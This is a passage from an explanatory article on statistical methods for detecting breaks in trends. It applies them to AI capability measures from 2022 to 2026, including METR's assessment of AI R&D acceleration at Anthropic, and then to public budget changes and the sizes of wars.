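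Analysts often leave out the uncertainty in a break's date. Hansen's best date for the doubtful GDP break was the last quarter of 1980. One standard method gives a 90% interval of three years around it. A more cautious method gives an interval from 1981 to 2011, which doesn't contain the best date. The same data did contain a convincing break in the size of the random ups and downs of GDP growth, which became much smaller around 1983, but this doesn't require a jump or bend in the trend.

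### Several breaks

A series may break more than once. If it has two breaks and an analyst looks for only one, the estimated date will settle on one of the two, given enough data. The analyst can split the series there and test each part again, repeating this until no part shows a break. The first date is then worth re-estimating, because the other break distorted the fit during the first search.

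The alternative is to search for all the breaks at once. With 200 readings there are about 20,000 possible pairs of dates and 1.3 million sets of three, so trying every combination soon becomes impractical. The econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron found a method whose workload grows only with the square of the number of readings, however many breaks there are. Searching for breaks together helps most when they partly cancel each other out. For example, a test that allows only one lasting change may barely detect a jump that reverses two years later.

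A forecaster mainly needs to know when the last break happened. Hansen advises estimating its date and using only the readings after it, though he notes that in theory the best forecasts also use some readings from just before it. Those earlier readings follow the old trend, so they bias the forecast a little, but when there are few readings after the break, they can reduce the forecast's variance by enough to outweigh the bias.

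### Segmented regression

In a segmented regression the two lines have to meet at the break, so *c* is zero and only the rate can change. This suits a quantity that can't move suddenly. It is a poor choice for testing whether there was a jump, because it will fit any jump as a bend.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the analyst needs a rule for when the improvement is worth having. A common rule is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for each extra number the model has to estimate:

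$$\text{BIC}=n\ln\!\left(\frac{E}{n}\right)+p\ln n$$

*E* is the sum of squared errors, *p* is the number of estimated quantities, and the model with the lower BIC is preferred. A bend adds two quantities, the change in rate and its date, so a model with a bend has the lower BIC only if it reduces the squared errors by more than about 9% with 100 readings, or about 41% with eight.

The second figure is less strict than it sounds. If eight readings came from a straight line plus independent noise, adding a bend at one fixed date would reduce the errors that much about one time in eight. Placing the bend wherever it fits best would make this happen more often. BIC is therefore a reasonable way to choose between curves on a long series, but it is lenient on a short one.

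### Predicting readings held back

Held-out prediction fits each candidate curve to the earlier readings and picks the one that best predicts the later readings, so it needs no critical values. Nagy and colleagues used this method, called hindcasting, on the costs of technologies. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves to the early data, including a straight line, a line with one possible break chosen by BIC, and several smooth curves. It scores their predictions, adds one observation to the fitted data, and repeats the process.

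They calculated errors over five horizons but decided in advance to judge by the six-month one, so they couldn't pick the horizon that gave the most interesting answer. They also checked whether dropping a single observation, or a block of a tenth of the data, would change the winner. On some measures, several smooth curves did about as well as the best one, so the results could support acceleration but not show exactly what shape it took.

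Held-out prediction is a good defence against curves that fit the past too closely, but it is weak at spotting a small jump. A straight line fitted to 10, 11, 12, 13 and 15 predicts 15.8 and 17.0 for the next two years. If the rise from 13 to 15 was a jump, the true values are 16 and 17, so the line has almost no error even though it misses the jump. If the rise was a bend, the true values are 17 and 19, and the line is two units too low by the second year. The method also can't reward a curve for predicting a break when all the fitted readings come from before it.

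### Errors that persist

All these tests are more likely to give false results if errors carry over from one reading to the next. A warm year tends to follow a warm year, for example, and three in a row can look like a new trend. If the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.5, 60 readings carry roughly as much information about a trend as 20 independent ones. An analyst who treats them as 60 independent readings will report breaks that aren't there.

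Climate scientists have faced this problem in testing whether global warming has sped up since the 1970s. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, looked for breaks in four temperature records running from 1850 to 2023 and found only limited evidence of a speed-up. The study's preprint, *Is a Recent Surge in Global Warming Detectable?*, also estimates how large a change would have to be for a test to detect it. Including this estimate is good practice, because readers may otherwise take a failure to find a bend to mean that there was none.

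Two years later, Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global warming has accelerated significantly*, reported a statistically significant rise in the rate of warming over the last decade. According to Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*, the two studies used the same statistical method, but Foster and Rahmstorf first removed known natural influences on temperature, such as El Niño. Reducing this noise makes it possible to detect a bend sooner, but the result then depends on whether they subtracted the right amount. Robert Lund, a statistician who worked on the 2024 study, was still less sure of an acceleration when interviewed for Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

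In Farmer and Lafond's cost model, each shock permanently shifts the level, so a run of lucky years leaves something that looks much like a break. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish such series from broken trends as one of three major advances of the previous fifteen years. A simple precaution is to look at the yearly changes instead of the levels. For the two series at the start of this section, the changes are 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, so a jump appears as a single high value and a bend as a lasting rise.

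### The newest readings

The tests are weakest on the latest readings, which are the ones people most want to know about. Leaving out the last 15% of a series like Hansen's means ignoring any break in roughly the last eight years.

Andrews later devised a test for the end of a series. It compares the errors in the last few readings with the errors in every earlier stretch of the same length, and raises an alarm if hardly any earlier stretch was as bad. Hansen applied it to the last three years of his GDP data, in two versions and at eight forecasting distances. One of the 16 probabilities was below 5%, and the other version of the same test put it at 29%. He found no sign of a break. (One low value in 16 is about what chance would produce.)

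Conclusions about recent breaks also tend to change. *Current Trends in the Analysis of Canadian Productivity Growth* calls the evidence for a slowdown since 1990 mixed, and finds that conclusions vary considerably from year to year as statisticians revise the data and new observations arrive. An analyst can easily check for this by rerunning the test on the data that were available one and two years ago.

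### Records and smooth curves

Many technology series contain only records, and records can rise when nothing is improving. Suppose a field has stopped making progress and each new product scores at random around the same average. The best of ten products will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above that average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. If companies go from ten releases a year to a hundred, the record will therefore rise by about one standard deviation. To guard against a similar effect, Epoch AI also ran its comparison on daily values along a line between each record and the next, so that faster releases alone wouldn't look like faster progress.

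A smooth curve can produce a significant result in a test for a break. The square numbers 1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100 have no break, since each step is two larger than the one before. But a Chow test in the middle of those ten numbers gives an *F* of 54, when anything above about 5 is significant for a break date chosen in advance. The *F* is high because two straight lines fit a curve much better than one does. The test correctly rejects the single line, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that something happened in the middle.

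The remedy is to fit a smooth curve as well and check whether the line with a break still fits better. *Significant acceleration of global warming since 2015*, from Rahmstorf's institute, PIK, describes how the climate researchers fitted both a quadratic curve and a line with a break. If both fit about equally well, the rate has risen but there may be no particular date to explain. Taking logarithms first also helps if the growth is exponential.

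### A trial on invented AI data

Researchers can rarely check a test for breaks against the truth, because nobody knows where the real breaks are. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, avoided this problem by using simulated data to test how soon the method would reveal a sudden acceleration in AI.

The researchers simulated AI models whose ability rose by about 0.55 units a year, the rate they had estimated for real models, until a chosen date, when the rate doubled. The difficulty of new benchmarks kept rising at the old rate. A typical run had 600 models and 30 benchmarks over ten years. Each model took a random quarter of the benchmarks, and the researchers kept only scores between 5% and 95%. They estimated each model's ability from those scores alone. They then fitted a line with one break to the leading models,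 estimating the date of the break from the data, and declared an acceleration if the later slope divided by the earlier one exceeded a set threshold.

With moderate noise and every model speeding up, this rule detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time the most. Increasing it eightfold, from half the baseline level to four times the baseline, made detection take 4.1 times as long. The standard-error formula near the start of this section implies a wait about four times as long, but for a different rule, so the close match may be partly luck. Detection was 27% faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter did (the paper's appendix gives this smaller share as a tenth). The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

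The rule is fast, but it often raises false alarms. In simulations with no acceleration, it still declared one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI progress has just doubled in pace, and the rule then raises an alarm. Even if the rule never misses a real doubling, the alarm should raise their estimate only to about 23%. Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. The rule compares two slopes without accounting for the uncertainty in either, and a slope based on three months of data is very uncertain.

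The simulations also contain only one kind of change, a single lasting bend, so they don't show how the rule would perform after a one-off jump, a temporary burst or a slow, continuous acceleration. An earlier break could also distort its result. If progress ran at one unit a year for three years, two for the next three and then four, a line through the first six years would have a slope of 1.5, and the latest doubling would look like a 2.7-fold increase.

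### Which test for which question

| Question | Test | Data needed | Commonest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trend change on a known date? | Chow test | At least three readings on each side, preferably many more | Choosing the date after seeing the data |
| Did it change at some unknown date? | Scan, with a bootstrap | Enough readings to leave out 15% at each end | Using the critical value for a known date |
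| Did it change more than once? | Bai and Perron's method | A long series | Stopping at one break |
| Was it a jump or a bend? | Estimates of *c* and *d* | Two readings after the break, or more if they are noisy | Deciding on the first reading |
| Is it a bend or a straight line? | Segmented regression with BIC | Dozens of readings | Trusting it on a short series |
| Which curve forecasts best? | Held-out prediction | Later readings that played no part in the fit | Choosing the horizon after seeing the results |
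| Has the trend changed just now? | End-of-series test | A long, stable record beforehand | Treating one alarm as proof |

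## AI capabilities from 2022 to 2026: steady, bent or jumped?

AI progress since 2022 has two possible breaks in its trend. The first came in 2024, around the time companies introduced reasoning models. The second came sometime between October 2025 and April 2026, the month the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone can check most of the evidence for the first break, but much of the evidence for the second comes from inside Anthropic and is confidential.

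### Reasoning models and the first break

In its April 2026 study, which judged curves by their six-month predictions, Epoch AI looked for the first break. It used four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of several maths tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, which tests models on writing code for classification problems. One of the eight candidate curves gave reasoning models their own straight line. Since the two lines didn't have to meet, it could describe a jump, a bend or both.

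On the first three measures, the pair of lines predicted best. Reasoning models started above the old line and then improved roughly two to three times as fast, so the trend both jumped and bent in 2024. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best.

Held-out prediction leaves out later scores when fitting a curve, but the pair of lines still had an advantage, because whoever chose to give reasoning models a separate line already knew how things had turned out. The "reasoning model" label also overlaps with other changes. Epoch AI notes that over the same few months companies let models use more computing power while answering, and relied more on reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Any of these could have caused the change. And if one of the smooth curves that did nearly as well is right, no single event explains why the rate rose.

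Epoch AI has two explanations for the exception. WeirdML V2 gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, and companies haven't concentrated their training on conditions like that. Or the index may have too little data to show a break, since it has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. If the first explanation is right, the acceleration is narrower than it looks. The three measures that sped up focus heavily on programming and maths, where a computer can check answers and so reward correct ones in training.

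### When did the time horizon bend?

The online post *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth in the time horizon at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. At the recent rate, it doubles about every three and a half months instead of every seven. The change looks less tidy in the figures from METR's series that Lee (2026) selects in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The last column here is calculated from the others.

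| Models | Time horizon | Months between them | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 30 seconds to 4 minutes | 12 | 4.0 months |
| GPT-4 to o1 | 4 to 40 minutes | 21 | 6.3 months |
| o1 to GPT-5 | 40 minutes to 3 hours | 8 | 3.7 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 to 12 hours | 6 | 3.0 months |

Someone who starts with GPT-4, in March 2023, sees a slow stretch and then a fast one. Someone who starts a year earlier sees fast, slow, fast, and might decide that the slow stretch is what needs explaining. (The first row depends on dating GPT-3.5 to March 2022, as METR's data do. ChatGPT, which made it famous, came out that November.)

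The date of the break also bears on what caused it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, so if the time horizon began rising faster in January 2024, reasoning models can't have started the change. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) lists only two of METR's record-setting models from the months in between, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two noisy readings are too few to tell whether the break came in January or September.

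The most recent row is the least certain, because METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since GPT-5 could therefore be anything from eight months to about six weeks. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the latest acceleration is real or a statistical artefact. Todd adds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the existing trend at a 50% success rate, but on or just below it at 80%.

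The faster rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons* predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of companies' computing power. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for something can increase that amount tenfold, and then nearly tenfold again, without buying more chips. After that, the amount can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power. If this is what happened, the bend of 2024 began a burst of faster progress lasting two or three years.

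### A forecast of a plateau

Ge, Bastani and Bastani went further in February 2026, arguing that METR's data fit an S-curve about as well as exponential growth. METR had considered an S-curve and put its midpoint far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

Ge and colleagues' curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. They warn that these errors aren't directly comparable because the curves were fitted differently. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the time horizon, while Ge and colleagues measured errors in the time horizon itself. On that scale, a 10% error counts a hundred times as much for a 100-minute time horizon as for a 10-minute one, so a few recent models largely determine the curve.

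Later models make the simple S-curve very hard to defend. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after this midpoint with a time horizon of about three hours, so the ceiling should be below about six hours. METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Even the bottom of that interval is above the ceiling. METR has since revised the tasks Ge and colleagues used, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A logistic curve's percentage growth rate also falls throughout, reaching half its initial value by the midpoint, whereas METR's doubling times had been getting shorter.

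A second model by the same authors has held up better. It multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. They prove that a series of such curves, each taking off as the one before flattens, can look like a single exponential until the last one flattens. In their fit, the language-model curve passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the reasoning curve would pass its midpoint in June 2026. Each curve can at most double after its midpoint, so the time horizon could grow less than fourfold after June 2026. Anthropic's internal scores from the following months suggest otherwise, but they come from a different measure.

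Ge and colleagues say they weren't offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth is plausible. They wanted to show that the exponential forecasts were fragile, and their argument about successive technologies succeeds in that. A forecaster who extends METR's line is also predicting that another technology will replace reasoning when reasoning stops producing gains.

### Was Mythos a one-off?

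Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, reported a "striking leap" in its scores on many benchmarks. The company also scored the model on its own version of the ECI, which adds internal tests to the public ones. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online essay about that graph, reads off roughly 153 points for Opus 4.6 in February and 161 for Mythos Preview two months later. At the old rate of about 15.6 points a year, those eight points would have taken six months. (The title claims more than the graph reading does.)

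The gain is small when measured in years ahead of trend. Two ordinary months would have brought 2.6 of the eight points, and the other 5.4 equal about four months of progress, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum. But in April nobody could tell whether this was a one-time gain or whether the company would keep gaining eight points every two months.

The graph could settle little, because Anthropic's own estimates of the acceleration depend heavily on where the break is placed. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it went from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The 67.4 figure is based on only two months of data, so whatever made Mythos unusual directly affects it. Both fits are also based on the assumption that the growth rate changed, which is the point in dispute.

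Other measures made Mythos look more ordinary. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was unimpressed by the 16-hour time horizon, because it requires success only half the time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he also points out that Mythos was close to the existing trend on the ECI, which covers more than software. METR's intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos overlap almost completely, so the time horizon can't show a jump between them either.

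### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They saw internal figures on computing power, staffing and use of AI, along with scores for unreleased models. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and about 15 interviews, and METR took no payment.

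METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

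The interval applies to only one way of analysing the data. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR apparently thought this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic may also really have sped up more than the rest of the industry.

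METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The slow stretch between GPT-4 and o1 in METR's time-horizon series fits the second warning. If the baseline period was unusually slow, part of the apparent acceleration is a return to an earlier rate.

### Could one jump explain the estimate?

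In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Thezvi argues that the unreleased models rule out the view that AI capabilities jumped at Mythos but improved at the same rate before and after it. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.) A sceptic could hold this view before November, and Thezvi grants that the released models alone still allow it.

A rough calculation with the figures from April mostly supports him. At the old rate, Anthropic's index would have risen by 15.6 points between October 2025 and October 2026. The 5.4 points by which Mythos beat the trend bring that to 21, which is 1.35 times the old rate. At 1.9 times, the rise would have been about 30. A line drawn through a jump overstates the rate, because it tilts to reach both levels, but with evenly spaced models a jump of this size can't push the estimate much past 1.5. That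 is the bottom of METR's interval. (All this assumes that Anthropic hasn't rescaled its index since April.)

So the Mythos jump could account for a good part of the estimate, and later models have to account for the rest. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* names three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, a released model. According to Infobae, METR said its figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

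A regular series of jumps is a faster trend, so the sceptic's case would still fail even if each of those models was another one-off. Their being one-offs would matter only if the jumps depended on something that will soon run out.

### Did AI cause it?

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called that figure very uncertain. Simply subtracting 80% of the extra 0.9 leaves about 0.2, so without AI's help Anthropic would be improving at roughly 1.2 times its old rate.

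The most dramatic evidence for this, and the weakest, came from informal polls on the company's Slack, where employees who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them, and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company proportionally faster. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and so far does little on its own.

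METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, with AI's share growing afterwards. A change whose main cause shifted over a year is probably not a clean bend and may be closer to a rate that keeps rising, as Christiano predicted for the period when AI begins to take over research. METR's figure is close to the doubling he expected for the whole field, but it covers only one company and the kinds of task that are easiest to score.

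A rising rate would be more worrying than a bend because it would leave less time to respond. METR saw no sign of a shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

### What readers can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's text, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to thezvi, the removed material included the analysis of possible obstacles. The published case therefore relies mainly on benchmark scores, although METR's researchers had seen much more. They say much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team.

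Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that explaining what caused the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

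His reason is serious, but outsiders can't tell a jump at Mythos from a bend by testing released models, and nobody outside Anthropic can test the unreleased ones that might settle the question. An outsider who accepts the bend is relying on METR's judgement and Anthropic's scores.

METR, which had less reason than Anthropic to slant the answer, said the company's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

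### Better experiments, similar results

TasteVal, the experiment-design benchmark whose break scan came up earlier, offers evidence from outside Anthropic. Each of its eight tasks is a small AI research problem. The tested model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI system, the same one every time, writes and runs the code. Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, recruited 24 human experts to attempt the same tasks, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

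Their main measure is how much computing time a model needs to match a given score. A model that reaches the score in 20 hours when the expert needed 40 has a multiplier of two. For leading models, this multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months. Over nine months, the old rate would raise the multiplier by a factor of 1.6 and the new rate by a factor of eight. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, though its interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37.

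The scan dates the break, with some uncertainty, to the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in late 2025, close to METR's date of October. The agreement is encouraging because the tasks are different and the model at the break came from another company, but it is too loose to confirm either date.

In the same runs, the ratio of a model's final score to the expert's doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Both results can be true if extra computing time brings diminishing returns. Suppose a score rises by a tenth of the expert's each time the computing time doubles. A model that becomes eight times as efficient would then raise its score by only three tenths of the expert's. A company short of computing power would notice the gain in efficiency, but a company that only wanted the best possible result might barely notice the higher score.

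Forecasts depend heavily on which of these trends they extend. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the 3.0-month doubling time into an existing forecasting model, its median date for superhuman AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive. It also assumes the new rate is permanent, based on less than a year of data.

### Naam's objection: messier work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technologist and author Ramez Naam says he thinks the whole argument is about the wrong data. He compares forecasts based on benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google have disclosed about how AI performs on their employees' real work, and finds that AI manages much shorter tasks there than METR's trend would suggest. The gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October than either an extension of METR's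 trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied.

Benchmarks select for tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. As Lee also says, real work often isn't like that. The goal may be vague or change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it.

Naam's data have a selection problem too, because people give harder work to an assistant as it improves, which holds down the measured success rate. Four months is also a short time to measure a growth rate. The figures leave out Anthropic, which Naam says hasn't released data of the same quality, so he and METR were looking at different companies.

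Naam and METR disagree less than his title suggests. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and a company's models can improve twice as fast on those while its employees' messier work speeds up much less. Naam's main disagreement is with forecasters who use the time horizon to predict when AI will do months of research unaided, and his evidence bears more directly on that question than theirs does.

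### What the next readings could settle

| Measure | Break | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, time horizon and maths index (Epoch AI) | 2024, with reasoning models | 2 to 3 times faster, plus a jump |
| WeirdML V2 index (Epoch AI) | None found | None |
| Anthropic's index (METR) | October 2025 | 1.9 times faster |
| The same, with all developers (Bot Mutiny) | October 2025 | 1.4 times faster |
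| TasteVal, computing time (Jaffe and Sherburn) | December 2025 | 4.7 times faster |
| TasteVal, final score (Jaffe and Sherburn) | None found | None |

Progress sped up mostly on measures that reward programming, maths or efficiency on problems with a clear score, so this evidence doesn't show that AI sped up equally at everything. The 2024 bend has much better support than the later one because it appears in three measures that outsiders can reproduce and has two years of data behind it.

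The scores of Anthropic's next models should show fairly soon which of the remaining possibilities for the later break is right. If Anthropic's index returns to its old rate, it will gain about eight points in the six months after October 2026. If it continues at 1.9 times that rate, it will gain about 15. A gain well above 15 would suggest that the rate is still rising. After three months, the first two paths would be only 3.5 points apart, which is less than the amount by which Mythos alone beat its trend, so a single release before the new year could easily mislead.

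Independent tests of Models 2, 3 and 4 would help even more, if Anthropic releases them, because they would show whether the scores that rule out a single jump hold up outside the company. The two-part S-curve also has a clear test. If the time horizon doubled every three or four months, by early 2027 it would reach the highest value that curve allows. METR would need longer tasks to measure this, since it could give only a lower limit for the time horizon of a model it tested in March 2026.

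## Wars and public budgets: judging a series by its step sizes

Tests for breaks look for the date when a trend changed. We can also classify a series by comparing the sizes of all its steps, regardless of their dates. This suits series in which large changes recur, such as government budgets and the death tolls of wars.

If each year's change is the sum of many small, independent influences, the changes roughly follow a bell curve. Most are close to the average, and only about one in 16,000 is more than four standard deviations from it. If long stability is broken by rare large shifts, the distribution has a tall, narrow peak and heavy tails, with more tiny changes, more huge ones and fewer medium-sized ones than a bell curve.

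The yearly changes in these two imaginary budgets both add up to 30 percentage points:

| | Yearly changes (%) | Kurtosis | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget A | 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 0, 4, 6, 2 | 2.2 | 0.14 |
| Budget B | 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 12, 2, 3, 2, 2 | 7.8 | 0.91 |
| Bell curve | | 3 | 0.12 |

Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from extreme values:

$$\text{kurtosis}=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum(x_i-\bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum(x_i-\bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

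Kurtosis is very sensitive to single readings because it uses fourth powers. In Budget B, the 12% year accounts for 99.7% of the numerator. A short series also limits the result, since ten readings can't produce a kurtosis above 8.1, however extreme one of them is.

L-kurtosis is calculated without fourth powers, using random draws of four yearly changes sorted from lowest to highest. Each draw gives the gap between the outer two changes minus three times the gap between the middle two. L-kurtosis is the average of this difference over all possible draws, divided by twice the average gap between two changes drawn at random. Evenly spread values score about 0, and the maximum is 1.

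Neither measure depends on the order of the years, so neither can show when a break happened. They can also miss a break completely. Five years of 1% growth followed by five years of 5% growth is a clear break, but the kurtosis of those growth rates is 1, the lowest possible value.

### Why budgets might move in jumps

In 1993 the American political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed that public policy changes much as Budget B does. They called this punctuated equilibrium, after the biological theory that species stay almost the same for long periods and then evolve quickly. Officials can attend to only a few problems at once, and committees, vetoes and existing laws make change difficult. Most programmes therefore get roughly the same funding as the year before. Neglected problems build up until the pressure to act overcomes this resistance, and the government then makes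 a large correction.

Resistance of this kind can turn bell-shaped pressures into heavy-tailed decisions. Suppose a government leaves a programme alone in nine years out of ten and raises or cuts it by 10% in the tenth. Its decisions then have a kurtosis of 10, even if the pressures on it had a kurtosis of only 3.

*A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2009) examined yearly changes in spending in the United States, Canada and several European countries. The changes followed a power law, meaning that their frequency fell by a fixed ratio each time their size doubled. This held for presidential and parliamentary systems and for national and local government, though extreme changes were less common in local budgets. In most countries, cuts were more likely to be extreme than increases were. Differences between countries corresponded to differences in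 their formal institutions. Jones and colleagues concluded that the general pattern probably comes from how people and organisations process information, while institutions affect how extreme the changes are.

A budget can be heavy-tailed even if institutions didn't resist change, because the pressures on it may have been heavy-tailed too. Wars, recessions and pandemics are rare and large, so a government that responded to each in exact proportion would also have a budget like B. The link with institutions is better evidence for resistance than the heavy tail alone, although countries with different institutions may also have faced different shocks.

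One programme rarely has enough years of data, so researchers combine many. This creates another problem, because the pool can have heavy tails even when no programme in it does. If changes in every programme are bell-shaped, but with a standard deviation of 2% in half the programmes and 10% in the other half, the combined kurtosis is about 5.6.

Two members of the 2009 team, Jones and Christian Breunig, warned in a 2020 article with Matthias Fatke about using graphs with two logarithmic axes to identify power laws, according to PoliSciData's *Why Log-Log Plots Mislead*. A power law is a straight line on such a graph, but other heavy-tailed distributions look almost straight over a limited range. PoliSciData's *Gini Coefficient Offers Clearer Measure of Punctuated Policy Change* reports that Constantin Kaplaner and Yves Steinebach proposed in 2022 to replace both kinds of kurtosis with the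 Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. These criticisms weaken the claim of an exact power law more than the broader finding that budgets combine many small changes with a few very large ones.

Most of the evidence comes from Western democracies, where detailed budgets are easy to find. Authoritarian governments are a useful test of the theory. They face fewer formal obstacles but may also hear less about problems, and the theory predicts opposite effects from these two differences.

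### Richardson and the sizes of wars

Each war adds one step to the running total of battle deaths, and these steps vary far more in size than those in any budget. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson found that their sizes follow a power law, in which the probability of a war with *x* deaths is proportional to *x*<sup>−α</sup>. He estimated α for wars at about 1.5, according to *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019).

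The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this with modern methods in a 2018 article and restated the results in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), which put α at 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. At that value, about 30% of the wars that pass any given size above the minimum also pass ten times that size. A war that has passed 10,000 battle deaths has about a 30% chance of passing 100,000, and one that has passed 100,000 has the same chance of passing a million.

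Wars therefore have no typical size. When α is below 2, the theoretical average is infinite, so the average size of actual wars never stabilises as more occur. Clauset imagines that Americans' heights follow a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking along a line of them would pass long runs of tiny people and might easily conclude that heights had fallen.

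### How long must the peace last?

Many scholars call the period since 1945 the "long peace" because it has had no war between great powers on the scale of the world wars. Clauset asked whether this peace could be luck. He used the Correlates of War list of 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003, and defined large wars as the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

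| Period | Large wars begun | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 (part of the above) | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

He then simulated many alternative histories that kept the real starting dates but gave every war a size drawn at random from the real sizes, so the odds that any given war was large never changed. In 62% of these histories, at least one 64-year period had five or fewer large wars. A period as violent as 1914–1939 appeared in 11%.

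The 62% is high partly because the quiet period could fall anywhere in the 181 years. If we fix the dates in advance and scatter the 24 large wars at random, five or fewer begin after 1939 about 10% of the time. That is much stronger evidence against luck, though still not enough to reject it. People also chose 1940 knowing that the Second World War had just begun, so it isn't a neutral date.

Clauset also extended the post-war pattern into the future, with one large war every 12.8 years. The pattern would have to continue for about 100 years after 2003 to become statistically distinguishable from chance. With no large wars, this would happen only a few decades sooner. He accepts that the process that produces wars may have changed after 1945, but argues that any change can't have been dramatic.

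### Looking for a change point

Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the same list of wars and found evidence of a change. They modelled wars of every size instead of concentrating on the largest. Slides from the University of Oslo give the kind of formula they used for the probability that a war has at most *z* battle deaths:

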